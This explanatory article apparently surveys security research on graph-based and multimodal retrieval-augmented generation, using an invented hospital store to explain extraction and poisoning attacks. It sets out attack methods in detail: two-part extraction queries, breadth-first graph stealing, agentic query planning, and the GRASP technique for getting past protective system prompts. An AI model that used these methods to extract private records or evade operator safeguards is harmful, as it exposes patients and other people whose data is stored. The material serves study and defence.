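# Security of graph-based and multimodal retrieval-augmented generation

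## How retrieval over graphs and images works, and where an attacker can act

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer questions using documents from an external store. A search component, the retriever, picks the few items in the store that best match the question. The system adds them to the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Organisations use RAG because a model alone can draw only on its training data, while a store can hold private records and recent news. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the process as y = G(q, D_q), where the generator G takes the query q and the retrieved documents D_q and returns the answer y.

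The simplest RAG systems retrieve from a collection of text passages. Graph-based RAG instead uses a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, drugs, places) and whose links are named relations. Multimodal RAG stores images, usually with text attached. Security researchers study whether an outsider can extract what these systems store or add false content to it.

A small invented hospital store is enough to follow both designs. It has six entities: the patients Keller and Lind, Dr Osei, Ward 4, the disease sarcoidosis and the steroid prednisone. Six relations connect them:

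- Keller – has – sarcoidosis
- Keller – takes – prednisone
- prednisone – treats – sarcoidosis
- Dr Osei – treats – Keller
- Dr Osei – treats – Lind
- Lind – stays on – Ward 4

The store also holds three captioned scans. Scan A is a chest X-ray showing Keller's swollen lymph nodes, scan B is an X-ray of Lind's healed wrist, and scan C is a follow-up CT of Keller's chest. The hospital must keep Keller's diagnosis private. The relation between prednisone and sarcoidosis isn't secret, but it has to be correct because a doctor may act on it.

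### From clinical notes to a graph

Nobody has to enter those relations by hand. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft GraphRAG, in which a language model builds the graph from ordinary documents, here the hospital's clinical notes. The system first cuts the notes into chunks. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the model, but the model then misses more of the information near the start of each chunk. For every chunk, the model lists the entities and relations it finds and writes a short description of each. Edge and colleagues note that the text may not state some of these relations explicitly, because the model is summarising. The graph is therefore a paraphrase of the notes and can contain mistakes even without an attack.

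The same patient appears in many notes, so the system has to merge the mentions. Edge and colleagues match entities by exact name. All mentions of "Keller" become one node, the model summarizes their descriptions, and a relation gets a higher weight if several chunks repeat it. "K. Keller" stays a separate node, which they consider tolerable because duplicates usually end up in the same cluster later. Exact matching would also merge two different patients named Keller, or the real Keller with one in a forged letter.

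The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected groups in a network, then divides the graph into communities and keeps dividing those until no further split is possible. On the toy graph, it might put Keller, sarcoidosis and prednisone in one community and Dr Osei, Lind and Ward 4 in another. The language model then writes a report on each community. If a community's descriptions are too long to fit in the prompt, the system replaces them with the shorter reports on its sub-communities.

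The system uses the reports to answer questions about the whole collection, such as which complaints are most common on the wards. It shuffles the reports and gives them to the model in batches. For each batch, the model writes a partial answer and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards answers that score 0 and has the model combine the highest-scoring remaining ones into a final answer.

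For a question about one patient, the system instead uses local search, which depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed by an encoder so that related texts get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the procedure described by Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system compares the query's embedding with that of every entity description and keeps the k entities with the highest scores. This step is called top-k retrieval, and the entities it returns are the seeds of the search.

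Microsoft's documentation page *Local Search* describes the seeds as access points into the graph. From them, the system collects connected entities, relations, community reports and passages of the original text. It then ranks and trims this material to fit the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. According to *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, a post by Bertelsmann on a company engineering blog, a relation is a candidate if a seed sits at either end, and a chunk of text is a candidate if it contains at least one seed. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *GraphRAG under Fire* that the ranking favours relations attached to entities with many connections.

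Suppose a receptionist asks which doctor treats Keller, and k is 1. The seed is Keller, and three relations touch that node, so the prompt contains the diagnosis and the drug as well as the doctor's name. The model may well leave the diagnosis and drug out of its reply, but an extraction attack (queries designed to make the system reveal its store) targets this extra information in the prompt.

Local and global search are no longer strictly separate. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* describes a method that combines them.

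### LightRAG, curated graphs and agents that walk

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a faster alternative. The system also has a language model extract entities and relations and then merges duplicates, but it leaves out the communities, as *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) notes. Each entity and relation gets one or more search keys and a paragraph of summary text. An entity's only key is its name, whereas a relation can have several keys, including broad themes. The model extracts specific keywords from a question ("Keller") to find entities, and general ones ("steroid treatment") to find relations. The system then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it found.

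The larger practical difference is that LightRAG can add a new document without rebuilding the index. It runs the document through the same extraction and adds the resulting nodes and links to the existing graph. This saves the hospital computation, but it also means that a forged document can take effect without waiting for a full rebuild.

Both systems store what Liu and colleagues call a rich knowledge graph, in which entities and relations carry written descriptions. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from a plain knowledge graph without descriptions, a graph whose nodes are whole passages, and a tree of summaries. They study the rich kind because, they argue, it includes the others as special cases and so gives an upper bound on what can leak. This is clearly true of the plain knowledge graph but less obvious for the tree of summaries.

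Curated graphs such as Wikidata, the open database that volunteers maintain, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms, store facts directly as triples of head, relation and tail. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that retrieve from such graphs. Some of these systems look for paths, which are chains of relations that lead from the entity in the question to a possible answer. Others score triples or nodes for relevance and pass a subgraph to the model. If a curated graph accepts edits, an attacker can write the intended relation directly into it, whereas an attacker who can only submit documents to Microsoft GraphRAG or LightRAG has to write prose and hope that the extracting model turns it into that relation.

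In another family of methods, the language model does the searching. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model starts at the entities mentioned in the question, looks at the relations leading out of them, chooses the most promising, looks at the entities at the other end, and chooses again. After each round it judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. On the toy graph it might walk from Keller to sarcoidosis and from there to prednisone. The search keeps at most three paths and goes at most three steps deep, which by the paper's formula takes up to 22 model calls per question. If the walk reaches its limit without success, the model answers from its training alone. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compared an agent of this general kind with automatic exploration of the graph and found the agent more accurate in most of its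 tests. However, every choice the agent makes depends on text it has just read, so a false label at one node could send the walk in the wrong direction.

### From a scan to an answer

Multimodal RAG compares pictures with sentences using a joint embedding, which maps images and texts into one vector space so that a chest X-ray lies near the words "chest X-ray". CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, is a common choice. *Beyond Text* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which each stored entry pairs a text with an image or a sound recording. The retriever embeds the query, compares it with the stored entries and returns the k closest matches.

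Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per item, but this example uses two. Suppose a doctor submits a new chest X-ray with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the database holds scan A at (0.6, 0.8), scan B at (−0.6, 0.8) and scan C at (1, 0). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Scan A scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, scan C scores 0.80, and scan B scores 0. The system retrieves only scan A if k = 1, and scans A and C if k = 2. Zhang and colleagues rank by straight-line distance instead of cosine, which gives the same order for vectors of length 1 because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos.

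Top-k retrieval returns k items even when they match the query poorly, unless the operator has set a minimum score. Without one, a question about football would still bring up one of the three scans. An attacker who knows nothing about the contents can therefore start with almost any query.

Besides captioned pictures, the material can include prescriptions, receipts and handwritten notes that people keep as photographs, as Zhang and colleagues mention. A system can also embed the scan of a whole page as an image, without first converting it to text, and have the generator read the words from the image. This preserves tables and handwriting, along with anything someone has added to the page.

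The system then inserts the question and the retrieved image and text into a template and passes the result to a multimodal model. Some of these models, such as LLaVA, accept images but reply only in text, while others, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, can also produce images. A private scan can therefore leak either as a near-copy of the image or as a description of what it shows.

Graph and image stores have also begun to merge. According to its code repository, HKUDS's *LightRAG* gained built-in parsing of documents with mixed content in May 2026. One installation may therefore now have the weaknesses of both designs.

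### Four places to act

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides a RAG system into eight attack surfaces: incoming documents, the query, retrieval, generation, the graph index, the image encoder, conversation memory, and the logic that directs an agent. It emphasizes two boundaries, one where outside documents enter the store and stay there, and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt and can influence the output directly. An attacker can act on the hospital store in four ways.

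| Action | Example on the toy store | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Question the system about Keller, or submit an X-ray and request similar cases | An ordinary user account |
| Add text | Get a forged referral letter into the clinical notes | A route by which documents reach the store |
| Add images | Upload a scan with a false caption, or a doctored page | Permission to upload |
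| Edit the index | Insert "Lind – has – sarcoidosis" as a link, or alter a stored vector | Write access to the graph or the vector database |

Attackers usually carry out confidentiality attacks, which reveal what the hospital wants to keep private, by asking questions. These attacks include membership inference, which determines whether a given record is in the store. Learning that a patient's file is in a cancer clinic's database may itself be damaging. The other three actions serve mainly for integrity attacks, which make answers wrong. Poisoning means placing or altering content for this purpose. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same distinction between leakage, which works through interaction with the model, and poisoning, which requires write access to the database. This distinction is useful, but the categories can overlap. A planted document can contain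 instructions to disclose other documents, and when a system saves its conversations, asking a question also writes to the system.

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the system and by whether they already know part of its data. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see answers, while a white-box attacker can also inspect some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's weights, the stored embeddings and the generator's parameters. For example, a former nurse who remembers some of the patient list but has only a chat account is a black-box attacker with prior knowledge, and can ask more targeted questions than a stranger could.

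However, "black-box" means different things in different papers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can only send queries. Liang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can add text to the corpus but cannot see the existing documents or the graph. Zhao and colleagues use it for an attacker who can read the whole graph and insert triples, and who lacks access only to the retriever, the language model and the prompts. This last attacker poses little risk to a hospital that keeps its graph private, unless someone gains access to the graph.

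"Targeted" also has different meanings for extraction and poisoning. In a targeted extraction, the attacker seeks a particular item, such as Keller's diagnosis, while in an untargeted one the attacker collects whatever they can. Liang and colleagues call a poisoning attack targeted if it must produce one specific wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

### Measuring success

Suppose an attacker has questioned the hospital system and written down four relations: Keller's diagnosis, her drug, her doctor, and a claim that Lind takes prednisone. The store contains the three about Keller, but the model made up the one about Lind. Precision is the share of the attacker's claims that are true, here 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the six true relations that the attacker found, 3/6 = 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives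 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. An attacker who reported a single correct relation would have perfect precision but a recall of only 1/6, and an F1 score of about 0.29.

Only the experimenter can do this calculation, because it requires the true graph. The attacker has no direct way to tell which of the four relations is made up.

The leakage rate and coverage are easy to confuse. The leakage rate is the share of items retrieved for a query that appear in the answer. Coverage is the share of the store that the attacker has recovered after all queries. If the receptionist's question had revealed all three relations around Keller, the leakage rate would have been 100 per cent and coverage of the relations 50 per cent. In a store with a million relations, revealing the same three would still give a leakage rate of 100 per cent, but almost no coverage.

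The usual measure of a poisoning attack is its attack success rate, the share of target queries on which it achieves its stated aim. When the aim is any wrong answer, this rate includes mistakes the system would have made anyway, so readers also need the unpoisoned system's error rate for comparison.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from systems that researchers built themselves, because they can then check every answer against the store. In query experiments, they act as users and have recovered parts of hidden graphs and exposed stored images. In poisoning experiments, they plant text before the system builds its graph, which can corrupt later answers, or add false image-text pairs. Some experiments assume deeper access and change the graph, the index or an agent's memory directly, while others adjust an image's pixels until the retriever favours it. These experiments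 can show that an attack works under stated conditions, but not how likely anyone is to try it. Controlled comparisons, which keep the model and data fixed while changing the form of the store, are better for testing whether a graph is safer than plain text. Reports of flaws in deployed products cover software in actual use but lack experimental controls, and surveys can cover only what others have chosen to study.

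## Query experiments that reconstruct a hidden graph

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published an early query experiment on graph-based RAG. They took 5,000 emails from the Enron archive and 5,000 doctor–patient dialogues from the medical dataset HealthCareMagic. From each set they built a plain RAG store, a Microsoft GraphRAG graph and a LightRAG graph. They tested each system with three language models generating the answers, and ran 250 queries for every combination of system, model and attack.

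Each query had two parts. The first influenced which text the retriever returned from the store, and the second instructed the model to write that text out. In the targeted attack, the first part named a disease or used the kind of phrase that comes before a phone number or email address. In the untargeted attack, it was a random snippet of web text, unrelated to the store's contents and at most 15 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The retriever still returned its closest matches, so even these snippets retrieved private material.

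With Qwen-Turbo writing the answers, the leakage rates were as follows. Each cell gives the percentage for entities first, then for relations.

| Data and attack | Plain RAG | LightRAG | Microsoft GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, targeted | 10.2 / 6.3 | 49.7 / 43.9 | 73.6 / 74.0 |
| Enron, untargeted | 9.3 / 2.6 | 45.3 / 35.1 | 68.3 / 67.4 |
| Medical, targeted | 22.9 / 12.6 | 40.6 / 31.2 | 68.6 / 72.3 |
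| Medical, untargeted | 9.1 / 0.7 | 30.8 / 21.2 | 72.8 / 68.3 |

The paper's text describes the 72.8 per cent in the last row as leakage of relations, but its table lists the figure under entities. The text also calls plain RAG's leakage on Enron negligible, which slightly understates a leak of 10.2 per cent of entities. On the medical data, plain RAG leaked almost a quarter.

The gap between plain and graph-based RAG is still large with all three models. The ranking of the two graph systems is less consistent across models. When GPT-4o-mini answered untargeted queries about Enron, LightRAG leaked 61.7 per cent of retrieved entities and Microsoft GraphRAG leaked 28.0 per cent. A leakage figure for Microsoft GraphRAG therefore describes the system combined with a particular model.

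The comparison itself also has a problem. A plain store contains no entities or relations, so Liu and colleagues had to extract some before they could score it, and they used the same prompt as for the graph systems. A graph system already has a list of named entities in its prompt and only needs to copy it. A model that reads ten passages of email has to compile the list first, and may choose different names. The experiment shows that a graph makes this kind of list easy to steal, but it doesn't show that plain RAG protects the facts in its passages.

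### Copied descriptions and copied documents

Liu and colleagues also counted passages of at least 20 tokens that the model repeated word for word. In the targeted attack on Enron, Microsoft GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo produced 3,854 of these passages, but only 27 came from the original emails. The rest came from descriptions that a language model wrote while building the graph. The share of original text was sometimes higher, as with LightRAG on the medical data, where it was 298 of 1,916 passages.

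They conclude that graph-based RAG leaks less source text than plain RAG but more structure. Their tables support only the claim about structure. In most settings plain RAG repeated no source text, probably because every query asked for a list of entities and relations. The graph systems could not leak less than that. Asking for the passages themselves would be a fairer test of whether a graph hides its source documents.

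The distinction may not matter much to the people in the emails, because the extracting model had turned phone numbers into entities whose descriptions named each number's owner. With Qwen-Turbo, the targeted attack recovered 727 personal details of this sort from Microsoft GraphRAG, 180 from LightRAG and 48 from plain RAG. The corresponding medical counts are hard to interpret, because the table lists 207 successes for plain RAG with every model but no verbatim repetition, even though a success requires a verbatim passage of at least 20 tokens.

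### How much the wording mattered

The second part of the query, the request to write out the retrieved material, made a very large difference. Liu and colleagues compared three versions on Microsoft GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo. The first asked for the context in general terms, the second asked specifically for entities and relations, and the third also insisted on full descriptions instead of a summary.

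In the targeted attack on Enron, the three versions leaked 1.0, 1.4 and 73.6 per cent of the retrieved entities. Leakage in the untargeted attack varied less between versions, at 13.5, 32.7 and 68.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe leakage from the first two versions as minimal. This is true of the targeted attack, but the untargeted attack exposed about a third of the retrieved entities in the second version.

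An operator who tried only the first version in a targeted test would have concluded that the system was nearly safe. Low leakage in such an experiment may just mean that the researchers haven't found the right request. The choice of request also affects comparisons between attacks, because an attack with a clever search strategy and a poor request can extract less than one with no search strategy.

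### From leakage rate to coverage

In the medical results for Microsoft GraphRAG, the leakage rate was much higher than the coverage. Over the 250 targeted queries, the retriever returned 4,827 entities, counting repeats, or about 19 per query. Qwen-Turbo disclosed 68.6 per cent of these, or about 3,300 in total and 13 per query. Even if none were repeats, they would cover only 27 per cent of the graph's 12,283 entities.

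Liu and colleagues measured coverage, which rose from around 5 per cent of the entities after 50 queries to just over 27 per cent after 250. This is almost too close to the estimate, since it implies that the queries hardly ever disclosed the same entity twice. That would be surprising in a graph where common symptoms are linked to many conditions, though the queries did name different diseases. The estimate could also be somewhat off, because averaging percentages over queries isn't the same as pooling all the entities.

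Even a perfect leakage rate, with the model disclosing everything the retriever returned, would have given the attacker at most 39 per cent of the graph's entities (4,827 of 12,283) and 22 per cent of its relations (6,151 of 28,046). To recover more, an attacker has to make the retriever return new entities or relations.

On Enron, LightRAG had a lower leakage rate than Microsoft GraphRAG but leaked more entities per targeted query because it retrieved more. It returned about 58 entities per query, of which 49.7 per cent, or roughly 29, leaked. Microsoft GraphRAG returned about 17 and leaked 12 or 13. Some of the leaked entities will be repeats.

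Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who avoided overlap between queries could steal an entire graph. They drew their own queries from fixed lists without adapting them to earlier answers, so they didn't test this.

### Following the links

An obvious way to choose the next query is to ask about an entity that the last answer mentioned. *GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack with two variants. The untargeted variant uses breadth-first search, a standard procedure that explores everything near the starting point before moving outwards. The attacker keeps a queue of entities, asks about the one at the front, and adds any new neighbours to the back.

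Suppose an attacker questions the toy hospital store and knows only that the hospital treats sarcoidosis. If the system reveals all the relations around each entity, the first three queries go like this:

| Query about | New entities | New relations | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| sarcoidosis | Keller, prednisone | Keller has sarcoidosis; prednisone treats sarcoidosis | Keller, prednisone |
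| Keller | Dr Osei | Keller takes prednisone; Dr Osei treats Keller | prednisone, Dr Osei |
| prednisone | none | none | Dr Osei |

The first answer already exposes Keller's diagnosis, and the attacker didn't need to know that Keller existed. The third query reveals nothing new and only confirms two relations. Two more queries, about Dr Osei and then Lind, would complete the graph.

The targeted variant uses depth-first search, which follows one chain of links as far as it goes. At each step the attacker picks the neighbour that looks most relevant to the target. To find out which ward Lind is on, the attacker would go from Keller to Dr Osei to Lind without asking about prednisone. In Gu and colleagues' example, the attacker starts with patients who had a particular heart operation, narrows them down to one with a later complication, and ends with that patient's medication schedule.

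Gu and colleagues score the untargeted attack with three measures. One of them, the node recovery rate, is the share of true entities that the attacker found. After three queries on the toy store, it is 4/6, or 0.67. It doesn't count relations or penalise invented entities.

Graph edit distance accounts for both. It is the lowest total cost of turning the attacker's graph into the true one by adding, deleting or relabelling entities and relations. The attacker on the toy store still lacks two entities and two relations, so the distance is 4 if each change costs 1. Gu and colleagues divide the distance by the largest possible cost to get a score, where 0 means a perfect copy. If the largest possible cost is for deleting the attacker's eight items and adding all twelve true ones, the score is 4/20 = 0.2.

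The last measure is the size of the largest piece that the two graphs share, divided by the size of the original. On the toy store this is again 4/6, because the attacker has every relation among the four known entities.

The experiments used MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from intensive care, and Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge. Gu and colleagues attacked LightRAG and the agent from *Think-on-Graph*, each with three language models. In all twelve combinations of dataset, system and model, node recovery was between 0.89 and 0.96 and edit distance was between 0.05 and 0.14.

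They argue that the agent resists slightly better because it reveals less at each step. The attacker extracted fewer entities from the agent in all six comparisons. But in four of them, the attacker's graph shared a larger piece with the original when the agent was the target, so the evidence that agents hide structure is weak.

Recovery was better on the MIMIC-IV medical records than on Freebase. Gu and colleagues think the models mixed retrieved Freebase facts with facts memorized in training, introducing errors. Memorization could also inflate measured recovery, because a model can name a film's director without any retrieval, and the attacker would get credit for "recovering" a fact that was never secret. The MIMIC-IV results are therefore better evidence of leakage.

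### Small graphs, busy entities and cut-offs

Gu and colleagues split the MIMIC-IV and Freebase graphs into pieces before running the attack, because working on the whole graphs was infeasible. More than 90 per cent of the MIMIC-IV pieces had 5,000 entities or fewer. Node recovery on MIMIC-IV averaged 0.923 for the smallest pieces, which had 100 to 500 entities, and 0.639 for those with more than 5,000. The drop on Freebase was nearly the same, from 0.913 to 0.626.

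They give two reasons. First, an entity with very many links can have more relations than fit in the model's context window, so the system drops some. Second, errors accumulate because each query uses names from earlier answers, and a name the model invented leads to queries about an entity that isn't in the graph.

Gu and colleagues gave breadth-first search, depth-first search and a random walk the same number of queries, and found that breadth-first search handled the second problem best. It can often find a missed entity again through another neighbour, whereas one wrong step can spoil an entire depth-first path. For the same reason, more links help up to a point. Recovery was best when entities had about five links on average, and node recovery had fallen to 0.673 at 20 links.

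Top-k retrieval also limits what an attacker can extract. If Dr Osei had 200 patients and the system passed only ten relations to the model, the attacker would see ten patients, and repeating the question would probably return the same ten. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack cannot retrieve lower-ranked neighbours. An attacker could still find some of the remaining patients by asking about other entities connected to them, such as their wards or diagnoses.

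The choice of pieces also affects the targeted results. On MIMIC-IV, the depth-first attack recovered the target's details with F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.92. But each piece of MIMIC-IV was built around a patient, so the attacker was searching a small graph in which the target was prominent. In a full hospital database, thousands of patients would share the same operation and complication, so the chain of questions would be much more likely to end at the wrong patient.

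Gu and colleagues also tried the breadth-first attack on Microsoft GraphRAG and recovered about 71 per cent of the entities. They attribute the lower figure to the community reports, which leave out individual links. The reports evidently still contain the names of most entities they cover.

### An attacker that plans

Breadth-first search queries every entity in turn, even when the answers have stopped producing anything new. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan the queries instead in *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*. They released the paper in January 2026 and published it in the July proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Two of them had also worked on the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

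The attacker in this design alternates between exploring, which means asking about a topic it hasn't touched, and exploiting, which means asking for further relations of an entity it already knows. It decides with the help of a novelty score:

novelty = (new entities + new relations in the answer) / (all entities + all relations in the answer)

In the walk through the toy store, the answer about Keller contains four entities, one of them new, and three relations, two of them new, so its novelty is 3/7, or 0.43. The answer about prednisone contains nothing new and scores 0. When the average novelty of recent answers falls below a threshold, the attacker concludes that it has exhausted the area and explores. Otherwise it usually exploits, preferring entities that have many known links and that it hasn't asked about often. On a small share of queries, it explores at random regardless of the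 score.

A simple program extracts entities and relations from each answer, and the novelty score uses this raw list. A language model then removes vague terms, duplicates and relations that the answer doesn't support. It applies extra scrutiny to any entity that suddenly gains many links, since this often indicates fabrication.

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same planning problem for plain text stores. It proves that an attacker who always chose the query with the largest expected gain would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the expected coverage of the best possible adaptive attacker with the same number of queries. A real attacker can't calculate the expected gain without knowing what the store contains, but a novelty score is a rough substitute.

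Yang and colleagues tested their attack on a set of clinical guidelines and a book about community food projects, using 1,000 queries per system. Their term "leakage" means the same as "coverage" here. All figures are percentages.

| Store | Entities: coverage / precision | Relations: coverage / precision | Best earlier attack: coverage of relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Microsoft GraphRAG | 87.1 / 87.1 | 80.2 / 61.2 | 56.0 |
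| Medical, LightRAG | 96.4 / 98.3 | 95.9 / 98.0 | 73.9 |
| Farming and food, Microsoft GraphRAG | 84.7 / 93.1 | 84.1 / 76.8 | 63.8 |
| Farming and food, LightRAG | 88.1 / 98.1 | 87.1 / 96.7 | 53.0 |

The two systems build different graphs from the same documents, so a higher number for LightRAG doesn't establish that it is more vulnerable. The precision figures show how usable the stolen graph would be. Microsoft GraphRAG's medical graph has 2,334 relations. The attacker recovered about 1,870 of them but also listed nearly 1,200 that weren't in the graph. A competitor who wanted a rough copy of the guidelines might accept this, but someone looking for one patient's diagnosis couldn't be sure it was correct. With LightRAG, almost everything the attacker listed was correct.

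Some of the advantage over earlier attacks comes from the request rather than the planning. The earlier attacks were designed for text stores, and one of the strongest kept its original general request. Yang and colleagues appended a request modelled on the third version from Liu and colleagues' experiment, with a fixed output format. When they used a general request in their own attack instead, coverage after 250 queries fell from 62.3 to 44.3 per cent for entities and from 46.6 to 26.8 per cent for relations. This effect is much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found in targeted queries. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests no single request is decisive for every system.

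They also tested the attack with parts switched off. An attacker that only explored reached 23.8 per cent of the entities in Microsoft GraphRAG's medical graph. One that only exploited reached 84.0 per cent, almost as much as the full attack, but only half of the entities it reported were real. Without the filtering step, coverage rose by about one percentage point and the precision of entities dropped from 87.1 to 70.6 per cent. Following links therefore finds most of the entities, and the more elaborate parts of the attack mainly keep the attacker from accepting invented ones as real.

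### From laboratory graphs to large services

These percentages can mislead unless the size of the graph is also given. After 250 queries to Microsoft GraphRAG, Yang and colleagues had covered about 880 of the 1,415 entities in a medical graph, or 62 per cent. After the same number of queries, Liu and colleagues had covered only 27 per cent of a larger graph, but that was about 3,300 entities.

The largest graph that Yang and colleagues attacked came from 20 novels and had 8,259 entities. With 2,000 queries, the attack covered 60.7 per cent of the entities and 52.6 per cent of the relations in Microsoft GraphRAG. Coverage was lower than on the smaller graphs, but the attacker also had fewer queries per entity, about 0.24 compared with 0.71 on the medical graph, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference was due to the graph's size.

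Gu and colleagues needed between 105 and 116 queries for every 100 entities. At that rate, a graph with a million entities would take over a million queries, assuming the attack works as well at that size as on small pieces, which their results contradict. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 of the 112,615 dialogues in HealthCareMagic. If the graph had grown in proportion to the full dataset, it would have had about 277,000 entities, and the same number of extracted entities would have been 1.2 per cent of the total. The percentage would probably be higher, because common diseases and drugs merge into existing nodes, so the graph would grow more slowly than the dataset.

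Low coverage does little to protect an individual patient, though, because an attacker who wants Keller's diagnosis needs only one relation from the graph. The leakage rate is more informative about this risk than coverage, as long as the attacker can get the retriever to return the right entity.

The laboratory graphs were also cleaner than a working database. Yang and colleagues removed entities with no links and kept only the largest connected part, since an attacker can't reach the rest by following links. Unlinked entities made up 6 to 23 per cent of the graphs. In a hospital, these might include a patient whose only note the extraction model failed to link to anything.

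Permissions also differ, because the attacker's account could retrieve from the entire graph, whereas a hospital may let a nurse see only the patients on one ward. If the system applies permissions before retrieval, a search that follows links would stop at records the account may not read. But if it has already written community reports from all patients' records, a permitted report could still contain facts from forbidden records.

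The results here come from systems without defences, although Liu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues also tried simple ones, and *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (2026) introduced an attack designed for defended systems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model monitoring, query rewriting or answer filtering. Their attack attaches the same request to every query, which an operator could easily spot in the logs. The queries in *GraphSteal* resemble ordinary clinical questions and would be harder to recognise one at a time, though a long run of questions that moves from neighbour to neighbour is itself a pattern. Yao and colleagues went further with plain text stores, where harmless-looking questions reached an average coverage of 66.8 per cent within 1,000 queries. A document counts as covered once the retriever fetches it, however little of it the answer reveals.

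Gu and colleagues argue that about 110 queries per 100 entities is too few for ordinary rate limits to catch. They measured how many queries the attack needs, but not whether anyone would detect it. An attacker might stay under a limit by spreading the queries over weeks or several accounts. It remains unknown how many queries a real operator would allow before stepping in.

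## Extraction experiments with safeguards in place

Liu and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack with protective system prompts, which are operator instructions not to disclose retrieved material, but these barely reduced leakage. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (February 2026), Song and colleagues found such a prompt far more effective. They sent two graph-directed requests from Liu and colleagues' work to Microsoft GraphRAG, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The protective prompt raised the refusal rate to 100 per cent for both requests, from 17.6 per cent for one and 8.4 per cent for the other.

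The two groups used very different prompts. Liu and colleagues wrote five and chose one at random for each query. Three prohibited sensitive content in general terms, one warned the model not to expose raw data, and one told it not to state facts found only in the database. None mentioned entities, relations or graphs, and a model may not classify a relation such as "Dr Osei treats Lind" as sensitive. Choosing prompts at random also hides differences between them. If one had stopped all leakage and the others had done nothing, average leakage would have fallen by only a fifth.

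Song and colleagues instead extended Microsoft GraphRAG's standard prompt with instructions not to reproduce the retrieved tables word for word or disclose entities, relations or how they connect. The two requests are for almost exactly the output that these instructions forbid.

How well the prompts work also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on Qwen-Turbo. When Song and colleagues tried the same two requests on Qwen3 30B, another Alibaba model, the strict prompt was much less effective. Across ten queries per entity, the requests still revealed about 52 per cent of the true pairs of linked entities in the Enron emails, although only a fifth of the reported pairs were correct. With GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, they revealed between 25 and 29 per cent of the true pairs.

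The results conflict partly because of how they were measured. Song and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry" or "unable". A reply can contain an apology and still summarise some of the material, which may be why GPT-4o-mini leaked 12 to 17 per cent of the pairs despite its perfect refusal rate. Liu and colleagues counted a name as leaked if it appeared in both the retrieved material and the answer, so even a cautious summary would raise their leakage figure.

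The wording is probably the main reason for the different results, followed by the model. Neither group tested the other's prompts, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Gu and colleagues also found protective prompts fragile. They instructed the model not to share retrieved content directly, but their attack uses questions that look like ordinary clinical ones. They suggest that a user's instructions compete with the operator's, and that a long retrieved text further weakens the operator's rule. A strict prompt may therefore stop open requests for the graph but not the same requests in another form.

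### How GRASP gets past the prompt

Song and colleagues designed the GRASP attack to recover all the relations of one named entity from a protected system. For Keller in the toy hospital store, these are her diagnosis, drug and doctor.

The query presents the extraction as a routine data-processing task on material already in the model's prompt, and doesn't ask the model to repeat or reveal anything. Graph-based RAG models have to pick out relevant relations for every legitimate question, so a rule against this kind of work would be hard to write without making the system useless.

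Even when the model answers, it may combine parts of different records. From "Keller takes prednisone" and "Lind stays on Ward 4", it might produce "Keller stays on Ward 4", which sounds plausible but is false. In a version of the attack that asked only for entities and relation types, 83.9 per cent of the false relations were such recombinations. GRASP therefore makes the model use an identifier to tie each relation to a single record. These identifiers don't have to be in the retrieved table, since their purpose is to keep the model from mixing records. On Enron with GPT-4o-mini, they raised precision from 34.4 to 64.9 per cent.

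The attack also varies its queries, leaving out relations it has already found. Some queries look for more relations of a familiar type, while others look for new types or move to another topic so that the retriever returns different records. A scheduler chooses among them according to how many new relations recent queries produced. To decide when to stop, it uses a Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much remains unseen:

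expected new relations in the next query = relations seen exactly once in recent queries / number of recent queries

If two relations appeared exactly once over the last five queries, the estimate is 2/5, or 0.4. Seeing many relations only once suggests that others remain undiscovered. When the same relations keep appearing, the attack has probably found most of what the retriever will return.

Varying the queries helped less than the identifiers did. Removing the variation lowered the F1 score from 65.6 to 60.7. Choosing variations at random gave 59.8, slightly worse than no variation, so the gain depended on the scheduler.

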